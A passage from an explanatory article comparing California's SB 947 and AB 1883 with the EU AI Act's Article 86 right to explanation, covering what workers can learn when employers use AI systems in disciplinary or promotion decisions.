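The law also gives employees less evidence for challenging a decision than an earlier version would have. According to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the bill once entitled workers to a copy of the last 12 months of their own data, while the final version entitles them only to a "description" of it. A description may reveal that the firm counted sick days, but a worker who thinks the software misheard her would need the recording. However, once an enforcement case shows that an employer used such a system to discipline someone, the employer has to prove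 that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 a separate California law, AB 1883, will ban workplace AI surveillance tools that infer emotions, with an exception for safety. It also reports that SB 947 is narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which covered hiring, evaluations and promotions as well. In California, SB 947 would therefore entitle Colin to an explanation if he were fired because of a machine's output, but not if he were denied the promotion because of it.

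The EU's Act goes further on this point. According to Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects someone, that person is entitled to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right was due to begin in August 2026, and the amended timetable does not expressly postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.
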